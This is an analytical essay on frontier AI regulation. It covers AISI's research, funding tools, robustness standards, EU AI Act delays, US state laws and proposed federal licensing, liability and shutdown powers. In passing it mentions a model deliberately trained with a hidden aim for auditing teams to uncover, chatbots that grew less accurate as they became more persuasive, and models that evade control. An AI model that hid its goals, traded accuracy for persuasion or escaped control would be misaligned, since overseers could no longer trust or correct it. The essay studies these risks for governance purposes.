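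A government laboratory is better for work that needs continuity, secret information or unreleased models. AISI does its own research alongside its testing. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations consistently, which other testers can use and check. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published a study by AISI and several universities in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute's main problem is that testing and research need the same engineers, and a test due before next week's release will usually take priority. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. This is nearly twice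 its annual budget and should ease the problem.

Prizes suit problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in the final, so they could count successes exactly. The finalists found 54 and fixed 43, and the winning team received $4 million. A similar prize could work for some alignment problems. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it, and three did. However, prizes favour large institutions because entrants pay their own costs until they win. Despite its name, the AISI Challenge Fund of 2025 was a £5 million grant programme, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

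Donated computing time lets academics run experiments on models they could not otherwise afford to use. A company can offer it quickly, and doing so costs the company less than the list price. In August 2026, the developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested project is to train a model to be better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them.

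But computing credits usually work only on the donor's own service, so the donor influences what researchers study. They are also easy to overvalue. In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and tools to the Genesis Mission. According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, the White House didn't say over what period, how agencies would share them or how they were valued. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is to get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab has to judge whether those companies' models help people make pathogens, it will need another way to pay for its computing.

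In an advance purchase, a government promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a specification. From 2009, donors used such a promise, worth $1.5 billion, to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. For AI, this approach would suit hardware, such as a chip that can prove its location, but not alignment, because nobody knows how to write the specification for that.

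Britain has used the method for industrial policy. In November 2025 ministers promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British AI chips. The autumn 2026 Budget added £80 million for a related scheme that pays British companies to develop solutions to government problems, according to the trade body techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Ministers could apply either approach to safety hardware without creating a new policy tool.

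### How a research result becomes a requirement

Research affects companies' legal duties only after several further steps. The history of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make an AI system fail, shows each of them:

1. Researchers measure a hazard. In December 2013, a team from Google and several universities showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misread it. The network took an altered school bus for an ostrich.
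2. Others make a repeatable test. For years, researchers tested their own defences with weak attacks, and in 2018 a review broke seven out of nine recent ones. In March 2020, two researchers in Tübingen published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment. They ran it on more than 50 published models, nearly all of which did worse than their makers had claimed.
3. Standards bodies agree on a method. The international bodies ISO and IEC published an overview of ways to assess a network's robustness in March 2021, and a method based on mathematical proof in August 2023.
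4. Legislators refer to the standard. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist adversarial examples where appropriate. Companies that follow a European standard approved for the purpose can presume that they comply with the duties it covers.

The last step is unfinished. The Act names the hazard and allows for a standard, but the ISO and IEC documents don't qualify. European standards bodies must adopt or replace them, and the European Commission must then publish a reference in the EU's Official Journal. It took more than ten years to get from the hazard to the law, and companies still had no approved standard to follow.

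The difference between the second and third steps matters to a regulator. Robustness can be written as

R(ε) = share of inputs the model gets right after any change of size ε or less

An attack gives an upper limit for R and a proof gives a lower one. The attack's figure is only an upper limit because a stronger attack might lower it further. Suppose a network classifies 94% of ordinary images correctly, an attack cuts this to 55%, and a proof guarantees 40%. R is then between 40% and 55%. A cautious regulator would use the lower figure, but nobody can calculate a useful one for a frontier model, because the proofs don't work on systems that large. Officials therefore have to rely on attacks, which can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

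Frontier models are also harder to test because their inputs are so varied. The closest equivalent of an altered image is a jailbreak, and nobody can list every sentence that might work as one. DARPA adds that results from fixed benchmarks don't reliably predict what agents will do in use.

A standard for frontier models should therefore specify who attacks the model, for how long, with what access, and what they must report. A named body can keep the list of attacks current. ISO usually reviews standards every five years, which would be far too slow for that list. AI Forge's six-month schedule for revising its research challenges is closer to what Harris and colleagues mean by regular review.

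### The EU's late standards

The EU tried to do the third and fourth steps at the same time. In May 2023, a year before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects:

- risk management
- the quality of data
- record keeping
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- procedures for checking that a system complies

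The standards were due in April 2025, but none was ready for companies to rely on when the Commission proposed a delay that November. The drafters were mostly volunteers, many of them employed by companies, and had to reach consensus across national delegations. They also couldn't simply copy the international standards, because those mainly help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

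Companies could legally comply without the standards, but they would have had to work out for themselves what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of robustness and defend their answer to a regulator. The Commission proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that standards were available, with final dates when the duties would start even if they were not. The Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the dates when it took effect in late July 2026, days before the first duties were due to apply.

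| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have paid for compliance twice, first based on their own interpretation and again when the standards arrived. The argument against it is that job applicants screened by such software must wait another 16 months for protection that legislators had already judged necessary. Both arguments have merit, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties together, even though some depend less on standards than others. Companies need guidance to know how robust a system must be, but they need much less to keep logs or put a trained person in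 charge of a system, so the EU could have started those duties on time.

The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late. These would have been quicker, but officials might have had to set technical details that they understood less well than the standards bodies did. For frontier models, the EU used a code of practice in place of standards, and the Omnibus did not change the start date of the duties for those models.

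A law that relies on standards should probably make official specifications apply automatically on a set date if the standards aren't ready. Otherwise, companies that would rather not comply have a reason to let the drafting run late. They sit on the committees that write the standards, and the EU has already given them more time because standards were late.

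## Writing the permanent law

A standard is not binding until a law refers to it. A legislature writing such a law for frontier AI has to decide whom it covers, what they must do, who enforces the duties, who pays for harm and who can order a stop. The EU and three American states have now made most of these decisions. Their laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do, and do not require them to ask permission first.

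In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. An analysis for the California Assembly calls the newer bill "much narrower than its predecessor". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that mirror what leading companies already do became law. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both follow California's approach.

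| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add smaller ones | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Company size for the main duties | No test | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
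| Outside audit | Not in the Act; the code asks for outside evaluators in most cases | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used outsiders | Optional | Every year, from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

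The penalties differ far more than the duties do. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum is $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, which such a company takes in about every 26 minutes. A developer that breached several duties would pay more, but the state laws probably deter developers mainly through the embarrassment of a public case.

### The fourth line of the Gladstone plan

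Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to go much further. They expected interim rules to leave gaps in the government's authority that only a statute could fill. In their fourth line of effort, a licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration would make its own rules and control both development and deployment. Liability would extend along the whole supply chain, and officials would have emergency powers for incidents too fast for ordinary procedures.

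The full plan gives an example of a licensing system with four tiers based on training compute. Below 10^23 FLOP, a developer would be free to proceed. Between 10^23 and 10^24, it would have to check what its model can do. Between 10^24 and 10^25, it would need approval and have to guard the model's weights, because a leak could not be reversed. Above 10^25, nobody would be allowed to train a model for the time being, because of the risk of losing control of it.

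A model could also enter the third tier by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that was then the usual measure of general knowledge.

### Whom the law covers

Which models the law covers depends heavily on where it sets the compute threshold. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by outside estimates.

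| Threshold | FLOP | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone example, second tier | 10^23 | 200 times over | 5,000 times over |
| Gladstone example, third tier | 10^24 | 20 times over | 500 times over |
| Gladstone example, fourth tier | 10^25 | 2 times over | 50 times over |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 2 times over | 50 times over |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Below, at one fifth | 5 times over |

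The Gladstone example and the EU both set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but with very different consequences. Above it, a European developer has to evaluate its model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents, while under the Gladstone example it would have to stop. Sympathetic readers who found the Gladstone limits too low thought a licence requirement might reasonably start somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a ban no lower than 10^27, which would have left Grok 4 legal.

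Gladstone replied that the figures were illustrations. This is a fair defence of the method, which was to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds. But readers treat a number in a government-commissioned plan as a proposal even when the plan calls it an illustration, so a drafter who wants to illustrate a method should choose numbers that would be tolerable as law.

A harder problem is that better training methods weaken any fixed limit, and a rough calculation shows how soon. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, roughly what researchers estimated for language models up to 2023, then after t months a developer can match a model that took C₀ with

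C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

For Grok 4, C₀ is 5 × 10^26, and C(t) falls to 10^26 after about 19 months, or around February 2027. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. On these assumptions, within weeks of that date a developer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 that no state law covers. The compute needed may fall faster or slower than this, but it would have to fall very slowly for a threshold set in 2025 to correspond to the same level of capability in 2030.

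Meanwhile, developers keep spending more on training, so more models pass the threshold each year. A fixed threshold therefore covers companies that are no longer near the frontier and misses efficient models that are as capable as last year's best.

Testing capability directly avoids the problem in principle, because a model can have a dangerous skill however little compute went into it. But a law needs a test that measures danger, and MMLU didn't, since models that run on a laptop now score above 70% and nobody thinks they need a licence. ARI, the advocacy group with a blueprint for federal law, would start with a compute threshold and have the regulator review it on a fixed cycle. The regulator would move to a definition based on capabilities once CAISI had helped it find a workable one.

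Someone also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of the legislature, while California officials can only make annual recommendations to legislators. A government hostile to regulation could use this power to raise the threshold until it covered nobody. A statute can guard against this by letting the regulator change the threshold while requiring that the law always cover, say, the five most capable developers.

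How the law measures a developer's size also matters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This exempts small companies, but also a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has nothing yet to sell. Such a start-up would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it would not need a safety framework. ARI's test of $100 million spent on training in the past year seems better, because the danger comes from what a company builds rather than from its revenue.

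Some legislators want AI law to cover more than developers. SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants everyone who designs, develops or uses AI to carry out due diligence, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). This broad duty suits the committee's main concerns, such as discrimination in automated decisions, because the harm depends on how an employer or a council uses the software. It would do much less to reduce catastrophic risks, which a handful of developers are best placed to prevent. A bill that addresses both kinds of risk needs separate lists of duties. Otherwise, the rules for frontier laboratories will be only as strict as a local council can manage.

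### Publish, assess, submit to audit or obtain a licence

Publication is the lightest duty. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about the risk and how they secure unreleased weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.

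The developer must also comply with its own framework. This requirement adds the most to existing practice, because the largest companies already published frameworks voluntarily but could ignore them without legal penalty. In California, they now face a penalty if they do. A company can still rewrite its framework as it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

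A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the results by the day it releases a new model. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The internal summaries are valuable because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that the public couldn't use. But no official has to approve an assessment, and the developer can redact trade secrets and security details from anything it publishes.

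Among the four laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. California and New York considered similar duties and dropped them: CSIS reports that legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and that the one in New York's bill met fierce opposition. The version that the state Senate passed of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these rules:

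- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor sees unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law, although the developer can insist that it read them on site.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has not, and how good its internal controls are.
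- Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit should catch a company that ignores a good framework, but it won't catch one that follows a poor framework, because the auditor checks compliance with duties that let the developer set its own danger thresholds. ARI calls checking whether a framework is good enough "adequacy assurance" and would reserve it for the government, which would set minimum standards for every framework.

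Auditors are also in short supply. ARI thinks no healthy market for them exists yet, so it would have government examiners do all the work at first. Private firms would join only in areas where the regulator certifies that enough of them are competent, and even then the government would assign one of each developer's two auditors. A Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Another, SB 813, proposed that private bodies authorised by the state certify developers, and an early version gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. That defence would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

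A licence puts the burden on the developer, who can't proceed until an official agrees. It is the only one of these duties certain to apply before any harm occurs, which matters most for models that nobody can recall once others have copied them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights raised approval before release as an option for high-risk systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

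Licensing AI models would be harder than licensing aircraft, because aviation inspectors know what makes a wing fail and how much load it should bear, while AI testers have nothing comparable for loss of control. A licensing agency would have to refuse almost everything or approve models on evidence it knows is weak, and an approval might then reassure the public more than it should. Licences also favour companies that can afford the process. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* argues that testing in general has this effect, because a company with billions can pay for an outside evaluation far more easily than a small rival can.

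OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Much of this is sensible. A company that ignored a public warning would have a lot to explain if the warning came true. The time limit is reasonable for a well-staffed agency, but it would be a serious weakness while CAISI is as small as it is now, because a company that wanted to avoid evaluation would benefit whenever Congress kept CAISI's budget small. A better rule would let the agency extend the deadline once, for stated reasons, when early results are alarming.

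### Who enforces

The American states gave oversight of frontier AI to existing agencies. Developers in California report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General brings cases. Illinois uses its emergency management agency in the same way, while New York is creating an office within its financial regulator. None of these agencies started with engineers who could test a frontier model, so they will depend on documents, whistleblowers and, in Illinois, auditors.

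Britain has engineers who can test frontier AI models, but no frontier AI regulator. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a campaigner's article in LabourList, argues that AISI is well placed to become the regulator because it already has the expertise. The Commons business committee wants a separate body. There is a good reason for this, since developers would probably show AISI less if it could fine them for what it found. But a separate regulator would compete with AISI for the same few engineers. One solution is for the regulator to hold the legal powers and commission its testing from AISI, as long as the law requires developers to give AISI's testers access.

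ARI proposes assigning a standing team of examiners to the largest developers, as the Federal Reserve does with the biggest American banks. The examiners would inspect safety practices continuously, while separate teams would test the models. Continuous inspection would suit the industry because a company can change its model, safeguards and internal controls between annual audits.

### Who pays for harm

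Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. It is attractive to a legislature because officials don't need to know in advance which precautions work. The developer, which knows most about its own model, has a reason to find out.

The full Gladstone plan proposes a duty of care for developers, which includes preventing accidental harm, securing model weights and keeping their AI from breaking into other people's systems. It also proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. A developer could escape strict liability by entering the licensed tier, even if its model was small enough to stay out. This would give a developer that privately thinks its model is dangerous a reason to ask for supervision.

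Strict liability encourages developers to take care even where a court couldn't identify a mistake. Its opponents say that a developer can't foresee everything a stranger will do with a general-purpose model, and that developers who publish their weights would face claims over copies they no longer control. A negligence rule is easier on developers, but the victim then has to prove what a reasonable laboratory would have done, in a field with few agreed standards. Published standards help here too, because a court can compare a company's conduct with them.

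Neither rule works well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster, D the damage and W the company's total worth, then the loss the company expects is

L = p × min(D, W)

Suppose p is one in a thousand, D is $100 billion and W is $5 billion. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year and the company's is $5 million, so the company has a financial reason to spend no more than $5 million a year on precautions that would be worth $100 million to society. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell enough of it. If they weren't, prevention would have to come from the other duties.

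The state laws leave claims for harm almost entirely to ordinary courts. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, for products sold from 9 December 2026, but it abandoned a separate directive on AI liability. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", meaning laws that protect a developer from claims merely because it followed the rules. That position is compatible with narrower protections like the one in SB 813, so a drafter should ask which kind a company means.

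Criminal liability addresses a different problem, which is that an executive may be willing to let the company pay a fine. The Gladstone plan would make it a serious crime to defy an order to stop or to breach licence conditions. Defying an order is easy to define, but breaching a condition could mean anything from leaving model weights unprotected to filing a form late, so a statute should list the breaches that can send someone to prison.

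### Who can order a stop

None of the three state laws gives an official the EU AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn. CSIS found that the newer bills had dropped the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which would have required companies to be able to switch off their models. A state needs both this duty and the power to order a shutdown, because a company can't fully carry out the order if it no longer controls every copy of its model.

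The emergency powers in the Gladstone plan range from suspending one licence to a general moratorium on AI development, and a company could sue for its economic losses if an order later proved unjustified. The risk of paying compensation makes officials think carefully, but it might also make them hesitate when the evidence is alarming but incomplete, which is when an emergency power is most useful. ARI's proposal instead relies on the courts, through its 72-hour orders. ARI also wants each developer's framework to state in advance the conditions under which work must stop. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, development or release would halt until they settle the dispute.

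Opponents of a stop power fear political misuse, and the suspension of Anthropic's models under export controls in June 2026 gives them a good example. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called that use of export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and described the result as a new licensing system. But the government acted without a frontier AI law. A statute would give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June if it named the officials who can order a stop, the evidence they need and the court that reviews their orders, and if it also barred officials from using export law to avoid those limits.

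### Ten gaps as a checklist

The Commons business committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, on 18 November 2026. Its list of ten weaknesses in British safeguards, as summarised by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), is a good test of any frontier AI bill. The table compares the list with the closest provisions in force or enacted elsewhere.

| Weakness in Britain | Closest provision elsewhere |
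|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | The American states define catastrophic risk but let each developer set its own danger thresholds |
| No legal power to access models | The EU AI Office has one |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires audits of compliance |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | California requires summaries of risks from internal use but sets no limits |
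| No compulsory, independently scrutinised assessment before release | California requires an assessment summary by the day of release, without outside scrutiny |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | All four laws cover incidents, and most near misses fall outside them |
| No power to halt unsafe development or release | The EU AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the market |
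| Too little protection where a release can't be reversed | The EU ends its exemptions for open models that pose systemic risk |
| Weak liability and routes to redress | EU product liability rules cover software |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers |

If Britain copied California's law, it would make some progress on about half the list but would gain no power to examine a model or stop its release. Those powers exist only in the EU, so the committee's bill would be much closer to European law than to American law. Britain would find little law anywhere to copy on containment and irreversible releases.

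The committee also separates three jobs that governments often confuse. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limit. This division is better than leaving the level of acceptable risk to a regulator, because how many deaths or how much disruption to tolerate is a political question. Developers would have to repeat their assessments whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or uses changed materially.

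Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response is due around 18 January 2027. The closest the government has come to a reply is the four guardrails Burnham set out to MPs on 30 November, which partly overlap with the committee's recommendations. But according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, whereas the committee wants transparency and evaluation to be compulsory. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the party has not yet introduced them.

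### The American argument over a federal law

The main dispute in Washington is over preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and renewed the Action Plan's threat to the federal funding of states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a statute. CSIS describes them as a lean outline with seven pillars, one of which is to replace "cumbersome" state laws with a light national framework.

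Supporters of preemption argue that a developer should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) notes that even Anthropic, an early supporter of SB 53, would prefer a consistent federal approach.

The burden of complying with differing state laws on frontier safety is still small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three state laws share definitions, thresholds and structure. A developer could meet most of their requirements by following the strictest version of each, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. The argument for preemption will be stronger if other states depart from this common model.

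Congress has at least four ways to handle the conflict:

| Approach | Example | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Full preemption of the subject | OpenAI's blueprint | States lose their frontier safety laws but keep others, such as those that protect children |
| Temporary preemption | A discussion draft of June 2026 | State laws give way for a limited period |
| A federal minimum | ARI's blueprint | States can demand more than the federal law but not less |
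| Recognition by the state | Illinois's own bill | A company that meets an equivalent federal rule has met the state's |

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism": states try out rules, Congress adopts the ones that work, and the federal law replaces the state laws. The federal law would include annual audits like those in Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's blueprint sets out preemption in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the new system would depend on. If Congress enacted preemption before these were worked out, the state duties would end on a known date, but the federal duties could not start until someone had written the methods. A bill could prevent this by delaying preemption until the federal duties are in force and the agency has the staff to enforce them.

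Temporary preemption gives Congress a deadline. If Congress fails to write adequate rules in time, the states recover their powers. But preemption risks leaving a period with no binding rules unless the federal duties begin on the day the state ones stop.

The Illinois bill offers a neater compromise. If federal officials adopted equivalent rules on incident reports and independent audits, a developer could declare that it would follow those instead. Breaking the federal rules would then also break Illinois law, so the state could still act if federal officials chose not to. Companies that want a single enforcer as well as a single set of rules would object.

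ARI's federal minimum would let states set stricter rules than Congress, though it would also preserve the differences between state laws that companies complain about. The entire federal law it proposes would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years looks long for the technical rules because the thresholds become outdated so quickly, and a regulator would need to revise those rules many times before the law came up for renewal.

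ARI also wants developers to report regularly on how far they have automated their own research, which the state laws largely do not require. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter and report any major change within four business days. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, and treats this as an urgent priority. A law that regulates models at release could miss the most important developments if companies use their best systems mainly to build the next ones.

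By the autumn the leading companies were asking for binding rules. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements, including rules for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on the principles of AI legislation. IBTimes UK reports that these include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. The companies' support weakens the claim that any binding duty would cripple the industry, since they would be the first to have to comply, although they also have an interest in rules that they can meet and smaller rivals can't.

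The Congress elected in November 2026 meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Until January 2029, a frontier AI law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, whichever party chairs the committees. His administration has asked for preemption of state laws and a light framework, so the bargain most likely to pass would have the states give up some of their power in exchange for federal duties that the White House can accept.

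## How interim safeguards differ from permanent law, and how to move between them

Until Congress strikes that bargain, federal oversight of American frontier developers rests mostly on the June 2026 order and the September accord. A government in this position has to decide how long it can rely on interim safeguards and how to replace them with a statute. The table compares interim safeguards with statutes on eight points.

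| Point | Interim safeguard | Permanent law | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An older statute, the government's authority over its own agencies, or a company's consent | A new act written for the purpose | Officials who borrow an old law also get its limits, as Commerce did when it used export law against a jailbreak. |
| Time to adopt | A day to several months | About one to five years | A legislature needs a majority, while a president often needs only a signature. |
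| Duration | Until a set date, or until officials change their minds | Until the legislature changes it | Companies spend more on complying with a rule they expect to last. |
| Coverage | Companies that agree, or that the older law happens to reach | Everyone the legislature names | The developers that most need supervision have the least reason to volunteer. |
| Power to obtain information | Usually reports, with access to models only by consent | Documents and access to models, if the act provides for them | Officials can't check a developer's account without evidence from inside the company. |
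| Penalties | None, or those in the older law | Penalties written for the breach | A penalty meant for chip smugglers may be far too heavy for a late safety report. |
| Review by courts | Often narrow | Usually an appeal on grounds the act sets out | A company that can appeal has less to fear from strong powers. |
| Ease of repeal | Often one signature | A new vote, normally in two chambers | An election can end an executive order in a day but rarely a statute. |

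Developers have as much reason as the public to care about court review. The June order limits the government to 30 days with a model and commits it to protecting the developer's secrets. But under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept its model for 60 days. A president could delete the clause that rules out mandatory licensing with another order, so a company that wants lasting protection from licensing needs a statute too.

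### Three meanings of "interim"

An interim measure can expire on a set date, like the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. Its content can also be provisional. The AI Diffusion rule had no end date, but Commerce issued it as an interim final rule and could revise it after reading public comments.

Chinese officials routinely label rules "interim" when the government is still working out its approach to an area, and such rules can last for decades. China collected value-added tax under "provisional regulations" issued in 1993 until a permanent law replaced them on 1 January 2026.

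A plan should state whether an interim rule will expire or be revised. A company may wait out a rule it expects to end in 2028, but if it expects officials to revise the rule, it will put its effort into commenting on the revision.

### How long each route takes

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the AI Office could not enforce it against providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect just under a year after it was introduced.

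One way to judge these lags is to compare them with the growth of AI "task horizons". METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Readings from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 put the doubling time of such horizons at about four months. After t months at that rate, the horizon has grown by a factor of

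g = 2^(t/4)

| Measure | From | To | Months | Growth at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June order | Signature, 2 June 2026 | Deadline, 1 August 2026 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| SB 53 | Introduction, 7 January 2025 | In force, 1 January 2026 | 12 | 8 times |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Enforcement, 2 August 2026 | 63 | About 55,000 times |

The last figure shows that this method can mislead. In METR's longer series, horizons doubled about every seven months, not every four, which puts growth from 2021 to 2026 closer to 500 times. We also can't assume that the faster rate will last another 63 months. Multiplying a 16-hour task by 55,000 gives more than 400 years of full-time work, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

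The comparison shows that a bill should not describe a dangerous model by what the best models can do at the time of drafting. Even at California's speed, the length of task they can complete would double three times before the law took effect. The comparison doesn't show that danger grows at the same rate as task length, or that slow laws are useless. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours, for example, works equally well whether an agent can work alone for an hour or a month.

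The starting dates also make the June order look faster than it was. Federal News Network reported that the order had been in the works for weeks before Trump signed it, in response to Anthropic's Mythos model. A fairer comparison counts from the event that prompted each set of rules. About four months passed between the restricted release of Mythos in April and the framework's deadline. The first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and EU legislators added them mainly because of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, 44 months before enforcement. The interim route was still about eleven times faster, but its framework is voluntary for developers, while the EU's rules impose duties and fines.

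Interim measures can also leave gaps. Trump abolished a safety review and later revived it with a new order (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). For more than 16 months, between the end of Biden's order and the signing of Trump's, no presidential order covered the safety of frontier models. That is long enough for four doublings at the 2026 rate.

### What survived of Executive Order 14110

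President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model weights.

Commerce collected its first reports in early 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) then proposed making them quarterly. The bureau published this proposal in September but did not finalize it before Biden left office four months later.

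Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the president's instruction but did not automatically undo everything agencies had done in response. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), Trump issued a second order three days after the revocation, telling his advisers to find earlier actions that conflicted with the new policy.

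Parts of the order survived where others had adopted them or the new administration had a use for them. CSIS notes that the order inspired the compute thresholds in the state bills. The same threshold, 10^26, appears in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The testing centre survived under a new name and now has agreements with five developers, up from two under Biden. In April 2025 the White House budget office kept the chief AI officers whom Biden's order had placed in federal agencies.

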